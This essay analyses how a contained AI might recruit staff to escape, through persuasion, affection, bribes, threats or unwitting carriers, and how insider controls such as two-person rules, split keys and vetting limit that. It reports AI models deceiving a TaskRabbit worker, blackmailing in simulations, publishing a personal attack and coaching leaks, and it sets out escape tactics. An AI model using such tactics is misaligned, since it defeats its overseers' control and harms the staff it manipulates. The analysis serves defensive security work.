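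## Whether an AI system could persuade, pay or threaten someone into helping it

The AI models that got out of tests in 2026 did so through faulty connections, without human help. If a company removed every such connection, an AI trying to get out would have to recruit staff, as prisoners recruit officers with favours, romance and money. In 2002 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would talk its keepers into releasing it, because "humans are not secure".

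To recruit a carrier, an AI would have to pick someone with suitable access, get that person to act, and keep everyone else from noticing. The carrier would then have to get past the guards. Researchers have tested some of these steps separately, mostly on people who had little to lose. Nobody seems to have tested them together on trained staff.

### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky offered to demonstrate his claim to people who doubted it. He played a contained AI, the doubter played its gatekeeper, and they typed to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. He would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game, and $20 in the second, if he failed to talk his way out. Both gatekeepers released him. Yudkowsky then wrote rules for later players:

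- The AI player may lie or make any argument, but may not offer real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time, but may refuse for any reason or for none.
- Only a knowing, voluntary release counts. A gatekeeper who accepts a dangerous blueprint from the AI has not lost.
- There is one gatekeeper, who has both the power and the right to release the AI.
- Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

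These rules exclude most of the people who could carry something out of a real facility. Yudkowsky noted that if security were lax, an AI could escape "by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone". His game did not test this. The janitor has no authority to release anything and may never have thought about the danger, so he could be an easier target than a gatekeeper who has resolved to say no.

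Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger stakes and won one, as he describes in *Shut up and do the impossible!*. That brought his total to three wins in five games. Even if those five were a fair sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

The gatekeepers were not a fair sample, because Yudkowsky played only against people who supported confining AI and could not imagine how one might persuade them. They lost little by giving in, and because of the secrecy rule nobody can check why they did. They might have found the argument irresistible, or wanted to publicise the dangers of AI. On the other hand, the AI player was only human, had a few hours and could not win by trickery. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". If the players reported them honestly, they show that text alone can sometimes change a determined person's mind,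 but not how often.

Other people have repeated the game with mixed results. A player using the name Tuxedage lost his first game as the AI in 2013 and won his second. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* attributes this kind of success to careful scripting and "emotional trickery", though Tuxedage thinks a gatekeeper should win by default. Someone else read the log of the winning game and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. The gatekeeper, SoundLogic, later reconsidered and no longer stood by the decision to let the AI out, but in a real facility the AI might already have left by then.

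Tuxedage then played two more games to find out whether he had been lucky, and lost both. He had chosen these opponents because they bid the most. One had agreed to pay $300 to play and another $750 if Tuxedage won, so the players were not typical employees. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another win for the AI player, but that conversation is also private.

### What the persuasion trials measured

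In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model moved people's agreement with a statement by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month after talking to one of the models, people still showed about 40% of the original shift.

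An AI might tailor its arguments to each person's weaknesses. In this study, giving the models information about a participant added only 0.43 points on average, but that information was mostly the person's age, politics and initial views on the issue. An AI that had worked with an engineer for a year might know about his debts and his quarrels with his manager, and the study didn't test how much that would help.

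*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI with people who earned money for persuading. In the first experiment, which had 1,242 participants, some took a ten-question quiz with rewards for correct answers while Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human partner argued for the right or the wrong answer in a chat. The AI was more persuasive in both cases.

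Not every comparison has favoured AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans across earlier studies, some of which tested models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations. A later set of trials used stronger models and much stronger human opponents.

In those trials, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI on 6,923 people. The AI's human rivals included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, the AI and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The table gives results from this work and from the quiz run by Liu and colleagues.

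| Outcome | AI | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion compared with a control group, on a 100-point scale | about 13 points | 8 points (elite debaters) |
| Extra donation out of £1, compared with a control group | 21p | 7p (professional fundraisers) |
| Quiz answers that agreed with the persuader | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| The same, when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

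The last row makes deception look more effective than it was, because even people who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. The AI's deceptive arguments lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, about twice as much as deceptive arguments from humans did.

The AI seems to have beaten the debaters by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the unrestricted AI. People seemed largely unable to tell the persuaders' accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

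An AI company could impose the same restriction by limiting the length and pace of a contained system's replies, which would also slow any leak of its weights through the text. But the limits would make the system less useful for research, and it would still be as persuasive as a champion debater. That might be enough to recruit a member of staff, since prisoners recruit officers while communicating at ordinary human speed.

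### From an opinion to a broken rule

A 13-point shift in opinion does not mean that 13 people in 100 will do what the AI asks. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults that studied both opinions and actions. The AI tried to get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in a control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second.

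The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the two effects were not significantly correlated. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. A mixture of all the strategies worked best for getting signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who had already supported the cause.

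This suggests that an AI looking for a helper would do better with an employee who already believed that the company was mistreating the AI, or that the AI's work was too important to lock away, than with its firmest opponents. The AI would only need to persuade that employee to act on their sympathy.

Signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, but an engineer who carries a storage drive out could lose their career and perhaps go to prison. The engineer can also take time to think about the request or ask a colleague about it. A company can warn its staff that the AI may try to manipulate them, while the participants in these trials had no particular reason to resist.

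The trials may understate the danger in other ways. Most people had one or a few short conversations with a stranger, but an employee might talk to the same system for hundreds of hours. The shift in opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but this fading offers little protection if the employee needs to stay persuaded only for an afternoon, or if the AI can repeat the argument every day.

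Repeated attempts at persuasion could also help the staff resist. In the quiz, people initially followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than the human persuaders' advice, but Claude's rate fell by about one point with each question. When quiz takers stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. An AI that planned to deceive someone about one important thing would therefore have good reason to be honest about everything else.

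All these trials also report average effects, but a single unusual person can cause containment to fail. If an AI could persuade one employee in a thousand to smuggle out a drive, a trial with a few hundred people in each group would probably miss the effect.

### Affection

People can grow attached to an AI even when it isn't trying to recruit them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite another campaign to keep it. These users complained publicly and had no access to the model's weights. An employee who felt the same way about a contained system might have a motive to save it and the access needed to do so.

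Something close to this happened at Google in 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer testing the chatbot LaMDA, became convinced that it was sentient. He found it a lawyer, at its request by his account, and published conversations with it. Google dismissed him for breaking its data security rules. LaMDA was far weaker than today's models and presumably wasn't trying to recruit anyone, and Lemoine acted in public and released text rather than model weights. Even so, a trained employee broke his company's rules on behalf of an AI, and the threat of dismissal did not stop him.

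Current models may be better at inspiring this kind of loyalty. People in the fundraising experiment rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional fundraisers. Tuxedage advised people never to play the box game against a friend, because he thought sympathy was so dangerous to a gatekeeper.

Staff who work with a system every day probably can't avoid becoming somewhat attached to it, but they are also the most likely to notice when it behaves oddly. Instead of replacing them, a company could weaken the attachment by wiping the system's memory between sessions. The AI would then have to win each person over again each session, though the employee would still remember the earlier conversations.

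### Payment

An AI with an internet connection can already hire people. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to ask for help with a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. A researcher had to operate the browser for GPT-4, but by early 2026 a website called RentAHuman was letting AI agents hire people directly for errands in the physical world.

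AI agents can earn money too. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions Project Vend, in which an AI runs a profitable shop inside an office. An agent with that income and access to a hiring website could pay a courier who never learned who the customer was. The courier could not enter a guarded laboratory, but a cleaner who already worked there might take the same job.

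An isolated AI could not reach the website or the cleaner's bank account, and it would have nobody outside to deliver cash. It could promise money after its release, but the employee would have to commit the crime first and trust the AI to pay.

The AI could still bribe someone with its work. It might offer to finish an engineer's overdue project, find an error in a rival's research or study a sick relative's medical records. The engineer could check some of these favours on the spot, so they would require less trust than a promise of money. They would also look much like the system's ordinary duties. But anyone can buy similar help from a public model for a few dollars, so such a bribe would be very valuable only if the contained system were far more capable than public models.

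### Threats

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether AI models would use blackmail. In one simulation, a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, according to Fortune (2025). The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

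The researchers had deliberately limited the models' options to failure or harm, so these percentages don't predict how often a model would blackmail somebody in ordinary work. The executive was also fictional, so the test measured whether the models would make a threat but not whether a person would give in to it. The persuasion trials did measure how people responded, but researchers had told the models to persuade, so those trials didn't test whether a model would try to persuade someone without being told to.

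Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the blackmail largely to gaps in safety training. Anthropic had safety-trained the earlier models almost entirely on chats, with few examples of an AI that could send emails or use other tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seemed to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and act like an AI in science fiction.

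The researchers first trained a model on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well. Its rate of harmful behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests, one of which was for blackmail. When the examples also gave the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a human on an ethical dilemma, worked equally well.

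Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but Anthropic had trained it on scenarios much like the test. In very different situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. A perfect score on the blackmail test therefore doesn't show that a model would never threaten the people containing it.

In simulations from summer 2026, Lynch and colleagues found that some newer models coached people to disclose confidential information. This is close to recruiting a carrier, although the researchers had designed the scenarios to bring out failures. They also describe a real case in which a volunteer software maintainer rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

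That agent could publish its attack because it had access to the internet. An isolated AI would have no obvious way to carry out a threat against an employee's reputation or family. It might threaten to act after escaping, but the employee could prevent this by keeping it contained. Its strongest threat would probably be to reveal something the employee had done at work, such as letting it see a forbidden file. Prisoners use small breaches of the rules against officers in the same way.

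A threat to reveal a staff member's breach depends on privacy. If supervisors can read every conversation, the AI can't offer to keep the breach secret, and the threat itself will be on record. Staff would also need to be able to admit a small mistake without losing their jobs, or they might try to hide the record.

### Carriers who don't know what they carry

If a researcher unknowingly carried a hidden message or program out with ordinary results, the AI would not need to persuade, pay or threaten them. The researcher would feel no loyalty to the AI or fear of it, and could pass a lie detector test afterwards.

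In *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player describes a game in which they designed tiny robots, and the gatekeeper's imaginary engineers checked them and released them into the atmosphere. The player recognised that a real AI would have escaped this way, but Yudkowsky's rules did not count it as a release. The rules make sense for testing whether someone can be talked into opening the door, but they leave out getting people to release something the AI has designed, which may be an easier way to escape.

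Deceiving a person about what they are carrying seems to suit an isolated AI best. It requires no money or outside allies, and the request can look like normal work. The hidden material must still pass inspection and then have some effect outside. A small program might do both, but a full set of model weights would be too large to hide in a research chart.

### The risk of asking

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue against assuming that an AI would always find a helper. They treat people as side channels, meaning routes that bypass a security system's formal rules. They suggest that an AI could never be certain of persuading someone and would risk exposing itself whenever it tried. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not tested it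 on people.

A simple calculation shows how much the risk of exposure could matter. Suppose an AI approaches employees one at a time. Each has a probability s of agreeing, and anyone who refuses has a probability r of reporting the approach, which ends the attempt. If the AI can keep approaching people, its chance of finding a helper before someone reports it is

s / (s + (1 − s) × r)

If 1% of employees would agree to help the AI and half of the others would report it, the AI has about a 2% chance of success. If only 5% of the others would report it, the chance rises to about 17%. The AI is equally persuasive in both cases, so a company can greatly reduce this risk by making it easy to report such requests and taking the reports seriously.

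The AI could improve its odds by choosing people carefully and first asking for a harmless favour, which nobody would think to report. Automatic monitoring could catch some approaches that employees keep to themselves. But discovering an approach stops the AI only if somebody acts on it, which OpenAI's staff failed to do after the alert in June 2026.

Critics of the RAND paper object that many of the safeguards it favours have already failed against human attackers. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, and an attacker who can manipulate staff can bypass radio shielding or encryption. The critics find the paper's case for requiring several people to act together more convincing, but doubt that governments could apply such a rule to every weapon, power plant and self-driving car that an AI might attack. That is a serious difficulty for the paper's larger aim of protecting a country's infrastructure,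 but it matters less to a company that needs to guard one building.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest requiring several people to authorise a sensitive act, or splitting a secret so that no one person holds enough of it. Supporters of larger groups of gatekeepers argue that several people watching one another are much harder to fool, especially if the company removes anyone who starts to argue for the AI's release.

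Opponents reply that each new gatekeeper has their own weaknesses. A company would presumably choose its best candidate first, so the average quality would fall as the group grew. The AI could start with the most persuadable member and then use that person to influence the others. Some also think a vastly superior intelligence would find five people hardly more difficult than one. There is little evidence either way. Yudkowsky proposed versions of the box game with a committee of gatekeepers in 2002, but nobody seems to have published a series of results.

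Much of this disagreement depends on whether the AI needs several people to agree or only one. Under *Guillotine*'s five-of-seven rule, persuading one administrator achieves little unless that person can win over four more. But most carriers can act without anyone else's agreement. If any of 50 researchers could leave with a drive, each new hire would give the AI one more person to try to recruit, no matter how many administrators had to approve a formal release.

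## Vetting, shared control and the arithmetic of insider risk

Giving more people access adds risk even if nearly all of them are honest. Suppose each of n people has the same probability p of becoming a carrier in a given year, and that one person's choice has no effect on another's. Each stays honest with probability 1 − p, and all n stay honest with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one carrier is therefore

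1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 500 people, this comes to 39% if p is 0.1% and 92% if p is 0.5%. Smaller groups are much safer.

| People with access | p = 0.1% a year | p = 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% |
| 500 | 39% | 92% |

The risk also grows over time. If each person has a 0.1% chance of becoming a carrier each year, a group of 500 has a 92% chance of producing at least one within five years.

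These values of p are illustrations, because nobody seems to have measured how often AI staff become carriers. Confirmed contraband cases in US federal prisons amount to about 0.17% of employees a year. At that rate, a group of 500 would have a 57% chance of including a smuggler in a given year. Georgia's arrests amounted to at most about 3% of its officers a year, a rate at which a group of 500 would almost certainly include one. Neither figure includes undetected smugglers.

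Stealing model weights is more serious than selling a phone, so p may be far lower for it. The National Research Council (2003), in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, presumed that spies and other major threats were extremely rare among staff at US nuclear weapons laboratories. If p were 0.01%, the chance that at least one of 500 people would steal the weights would be about 5% a year. But p covers only people who act knowingly, and employees who carry something unknowingly are probably much more common.

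People also differ in how likely they are to become carriers. Suppose 450 researchers each have a 0.05% chance and 50 badly paid contractors, such as cleaners, each have a 2% chance. The chance of at least one carrier is 71% for the whole group, compared with 20% for the researchers alone. A company that vetted its researchers thoroughly but left the vetting of contractors to a supplier would be addressing the source of less than a fifth of the expected carriers.

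### The two-person rule

Under a two-person rule, a carrier needs a partner. Suppose the company divides its 500 people into 250 fixed pairs and never lets anyone handle the weights alone. If p is 0.5%, the chance that both members of a particular pair are corrupt is 0.005², or one in 40,000. The chance that at least one of the 250 pairs is wholly corrupt is 1 − (1 − 0.000025)²⁵⁰, or about 0.6%, compared with 92% without the rule.

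That result assumes that partners don't influence each other. Suppose instead that a corrupt member wins over an honest partner one time in ten. About 1% of pairs start with exactly one corrupt member, and a tenth of those become wholly corrupt. Including the rare pairs in which both members were corrupt from the start, each pair has a 0.102% chance of being wholly corrupt, and there is a 22.5% chance that at least one of the 250 pairs is.

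The rule still helps a great deal, but the risk is now about 36 times higher than in the first calculation, and nearly all of it comes from persuasion. The company could cut the risk to about 12% by halving either p or the chance that a corrupt employee wins over a partner.

Real insiders influence one another. Courts convicted 24 officers in the Baltimore jail case, which would be very unlikely if each had decided alone. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a database in which about 10% of insider crimes were conspiracies, and a survey of nuclear security experts in which none rated an insider conspiracy as a highly credible threat.

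An outsider can also put pressure on both partners at once. The Northern Bank in Northern Ireland had a vault that only two managers together could open. In 2004, thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, forced the managers to help and stole £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager as a willing participant, but he was acquitted. If an AI company had even a 1% chance a year of facing an attack like this, that alone would exceed the 0.6% risk of two partners being independently corrupt.

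### Rotation and split secrets

A corrupt engineer who shares every shift with the same colleague has plenty of time to persuade them to collude. NIST's guidance, which Thiergart and colleagues build into their draft standard, suggests rotating the people who authorise sensitive acts to reduce this risk. If the company picks new pairs at short notice, the engineer doesn't know in advance whom to win over, and each new partner they approach might report them.

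A less obvious drawback of rotation is that it can bring corrupt people together. At p = 0.5%, a group of 500 includes 2.5 corrupt people on average. If they are all corrupt from the start of the year and the company draws new pairs at random for each of 230 shifts, there is about an even chance that two of them will be paired during the year. This helps them only if they recognise each other, and a single shift gives them little time to risk asking. But two people who have already agreed to collude can wait until the rota pairs them. Rotation therefore works better against slow persuasion than against an existing conspiracy.

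A company can also split a secret, such as the key that decrypts the weights, so that any k of n people can rebuild it but k − 1 of them can't. The simplest version uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The company picks a slope at random, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It then gives three people one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off 7 where it crosses the vertical axis. Someone with only one point could draw a line through it that crosses the axis at any height.

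To require three people to agree, the company uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Higher-order curves work for larger groups. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that anyone with too few shares learns nothing about the secret.

Shared control protects much less when all the administrators can fail for the same reason. The *Guillotine* design requires five of its seven administrators to agree before anyone loosens the AI's isolation. If p is 0.5% and they fail independently, the chance that at least five are corrupt in a given year is about one in 15 billion. That figure is not a reliable estimate of the risk, because the same forged order, or the same argument from the AI, could fool all seven. If the chance of that is one in 1,000 each year, the true risk is at least one in 1,000, and requiring all seven to agree would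 not bring it below that.

Larger groups are also harder to assemble. If each administrator is unreachable 10% of the time, at least five of the seven are available 97% of the time, but all seven are available only 48% of the time.

Split keys protect the weights only while the weights are encrypted. Once a computer decrypts them to run the model, an engineer who can read its memory doesn't need anyone's share of the key. Thiergart and colleagues therefore also require two authorised people to be present in a protected room at all times. But a second person helps only if they pay attention and understand the work. A guard who watches a technician replace a circuit board may not know whether it is the right one.

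### Vetting and lie detectors

Vetting aims to lower p. If it removed half of the future carriers from a group of 500 with p at 0.5%, the yearly risk would fall from 92% to 71%. Cutting the group to 50 people would lower the risk to 22% without any vetting. The company would have to identify nine out of ten future carriers to achieve the same by vetting alone.

Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting, depending on a person's access. Everyone would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the two highest levels, investigators would also interview applicants and their references. The company would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. But a private company can use only sources lawfully open to it. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues call such vetting "inherently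 limited" and leave open whether companies would need the government's help.

Even a perfect check of someone's past can't rule out a later change. Bunn and Sagan describe Leonid Smirnov, a trusted longtime employee of a Russian nuclear plant who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Recruiters can also lie about who they are and what they want. An engineer who thinks AI progress is too fast might agree to help an apparent campaign to slow it down, and would have no disloyalty to hide in an interview.

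Governments have tried to detect hidden disloyalty with the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. In 1999 Congress expanded mandatory polygraph testing at the US Energy Department to 13,000 people, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

The National Research Council worked through an example in which 10 of 10,000 employees are spies. It assumed a more accurate test than the evidence supports.

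| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive enough to catch 80% of spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Strict, to avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the sensitive setting, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who fails. The test fails only 16% of loyal employees, but there are 999 of them for each spy. Doctors can follow a poor screening test with a better one, but the council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. A company with 500 staff and the same proportion of spies would have half a spy on average, and about 80 loyal employees would fail.

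Screening is also harder than the research suggests. The council based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies of specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, in which the question had a clear answer. An employee asked whether they have *ever* revealed secret information may not know the answer. A trained spy may also be able to alter the responses a polygraph records. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his polygraph tests.

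The council still thought polygraphs might deter some spies and prompt some confessions, because people believe they work. It warned that the same belief could lead managers to relax other precautions.

### Watching people after they are hired

Nuclear organisations also monitor staff after hiring them. Personnel reliability programmes look for drug abuse, mental illness, money trouble or a change of allegiance, and take people off sensitive work if they find a problem. The number of people removed is a poor guide to p. If a programme removed 20 people out of 500 in a year, most of them might have been ill or drinking too much and would never have stolen anything. The programme might also have missed someone who would steal but showed no sign of illness or heavy drinking.

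Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97% of the saboteurs had worried colleagues or supervisors beforehand. The study started from known saboteurs, so this figure doesn't show how likely an employee who worries colleagues is to commit sabotage. Suppose 10% of innocent employees also worry their colleagues in a given year. In a group of 500 with 2.5 future saboteurs, about 52 people would raise concern, and only about one in 20 of them would be a saboteur. A quiet conversation or a temporary limit on access would be a reasonable response to such concern, but dismissal usually would not.

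Organisations also miss much clearer warnings. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, had spent years defending suicide bombers in front of colleagues, yet his written reviews remained positive. Removing him would have taken a lot of work, the army was short of psychiatrists, and he was about to transfer to another base, where other people would have to deal with him.

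### Habits that help insiders

Bunn and Sagan collected security failures from nuclear sites, banks, armies and intelligence agencies. Because they chose only failures, their collection can't show how often any safeguard works. It is more useful for finding mistakes that recur in very different organisations.

One mistake is to assume that a carefully chosen elite is loyal. This may be a particular danger for AI companies, which compete for exceptional people and whose staff often share a strong sense of mission. Managers also tend to trust employees they like. One of the two bodyguards who assassinated the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984 was her personal favourite. Hiring more guards doesn't necessarily help, since guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites in one database.

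Another mistake is to rely on a single device. Researchers tested 120 types of tamper-evident seal and defeated every one without being detected by the usual inspection, in about five minutes on average. At a Russian nuclear institute, staff leaving the vault had to pass an American radiation detector and a less sensitive Russian one. Fumes from the building next door set off the American detector every Thursday, so the staff switched it off on Thursdays, and anyone who worked there knew to choose that day for a theft.

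Staff also bend rules that get in the way of their work, and managers may encourage it. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, the guards' employer earned $2.2 million in bonuses for excellent results in mock attacks. Investigators later found that its managers had told the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the attackers would target. An AI company that tests its door searches with hidden drives should therefore keep the date from the people it is testing and from anyone whose bonus depends on the result.

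Bunn and Sagan recommend removing pointless rules, because people who learn to ignore a silly rule may start to ignore important ones. They also recommend treating staff well. A working complaints process costs far less than an armed guard, and in the sabotage study, 92% of the cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute.

### What AI companies could do

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts protective measures into five security levels by the attacker they should stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers making a moderate effort, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

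The security levels therefore don't require protection against insiders until level 3, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a level 2 system. A company could truthfully claim to have reached level 2 without any plan for a dishonest employee.

At level 3, RAND would limit how many people have each type of access. Up to 100 people could run their own programs on the weights, with a cap on how much data they could take out. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. All of them would undergo extensive screening every six months. At p = 0.5%, the chance of at least one carrier in a year would be 39% among the 100, 22% among the 50 and 10% among the 20.

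The cap on data makes the largest group less dangerous than its 39% figure suggests. Under the 1-gigabyte monthly allowance that RAND gives as an example, a thief would need 17 years to remove even the compressed, 203-gigabyte version of the largest Llama 3.1 model. The 50 people on the isolated network have no such cap, so security there depends on keeping storage devices out of the room, a task at which prisons often fail.

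Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless access falls to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Keeping the group small reduces risk mainly when its members could each take all the weights at once, so a hundred researchers with tight data caps may be safer than 20 with portable drives.

At level 4, guards and electronic systems would prevent even two people from reaching the weights without further approval, which gives some protection if both are corrupt. Changes to the code that controls access would be delayed at least 24 hours so that others could spot malicious ones. At level 5, nobody could work on the system alone, and staff with sensitive access would get personal protection, partly so that criminals could not threaten them as they did the Northern Bank managers. RAND said in 2024 that no company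 could yet achieve level 5.

Companies' commitments are less clear, and they can change. RAND noted in 2024 that companies' voluntary safety policies tied security to a model's risk but did not yet include concrete plans. In May 2025, shortly before first applying its ASL-3 security standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Companies don't publish which of RAND's security levels they have reached. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own laptops.

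RAND has since extended the scheme to the ideas behind AI models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that a valuable technique can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The people they consulted rated human threats as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, including amateurs.

Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only part of the information. Suppose a company divides a method into ten parts and tells each part to a different 50 of its 500 staff. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year, and leaks are independent, the chance that at least one part leaks is 92%, but the chance that all ten do is less than one in a million. But if a single manager knows all ten parts, there is a 0.5% chance that the manager leaks everything. The company therefore has to watch its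 senior staff most closely, and they are probably the hardest to watch.

### What the controls cost

Shared control slows research. A two-hour job takes four hours of staff time when a second person must be present, and it has to wait if that person is ill. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive programming in the areas that hold the weights, so a researcher with a new idea would need to have the code tested and signed before running it. RAND notes that many popular tools for debugging a model or studying how it works need full access to the weights and would break its level 3 rules.

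A company may also have to give more people access so that nobody works alone. If it goes from 50 people working alone to 50 pairs, the chance that the group includes a carrier rises from 22% to 39%. But the chance that both people in at least one pair are corrupt is only about 5%, even if carriers win over one in ten honest partners. Adding people therefore reduces the risk if the company enforces the two-person rule, but increases it if colleagues let each other in alone.

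Strict controls could also put off recruits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest levels of protection to include limits on researchers' travel and communication, and Thiergart and colleagues would restrict what the most trusted staff may do after leaving. A researcher with offers from several companies can avoid these limits by joining a less strict one. A strict project short of staff might slow down or, worse, hire people it would otherwise reject, as prisons do when they can't fill their posts.

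Surveillance may make some loyal employees disloyal. In the company of 500 with half a spy on average, about 80 loyal people would fail the sensitive polygraph. If one in 50 of them became angry enough to steal something, the test would create 1.6 carriers, about three times the expected number of spies. Companies can reduce this danger by monitoring access to the weights closely and leaving people's private lives mostly alone.

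Secrecy also makes it harder to expose wrongdoing by the company. The checks that stop a thief from taking files would also stop an engineer from taking evidence of a dangerous model to a regulator. Managers could also more easily guess who had complained, because each compartment would have fewer people. The risk is plausible, since OpenAI employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet about an incident in 2026.

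Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers this problem for a hypothetical secret project run by the US government. She proposes a channel that would have to resolve safety concerns as well as receive them, with a representative to speak for employees so that they could stay anonymous. She also suggests legal protection for staff who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. RAND's level 4 includes a narrower safeguard, instructions for contacting an outside body such as the FBI when staff suspect illegitimate access involving a senior official.

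Such channels could be abused, for instance by a spy who poses as a whistleblower to get documents out. A company can limit this risk by having cleared outside inspectors read the evidence on site. The channels could also lower p, because an engineer who believes the company is hiding something terrible, and has no lawful way to report it, has a strong reason to become a carrier.
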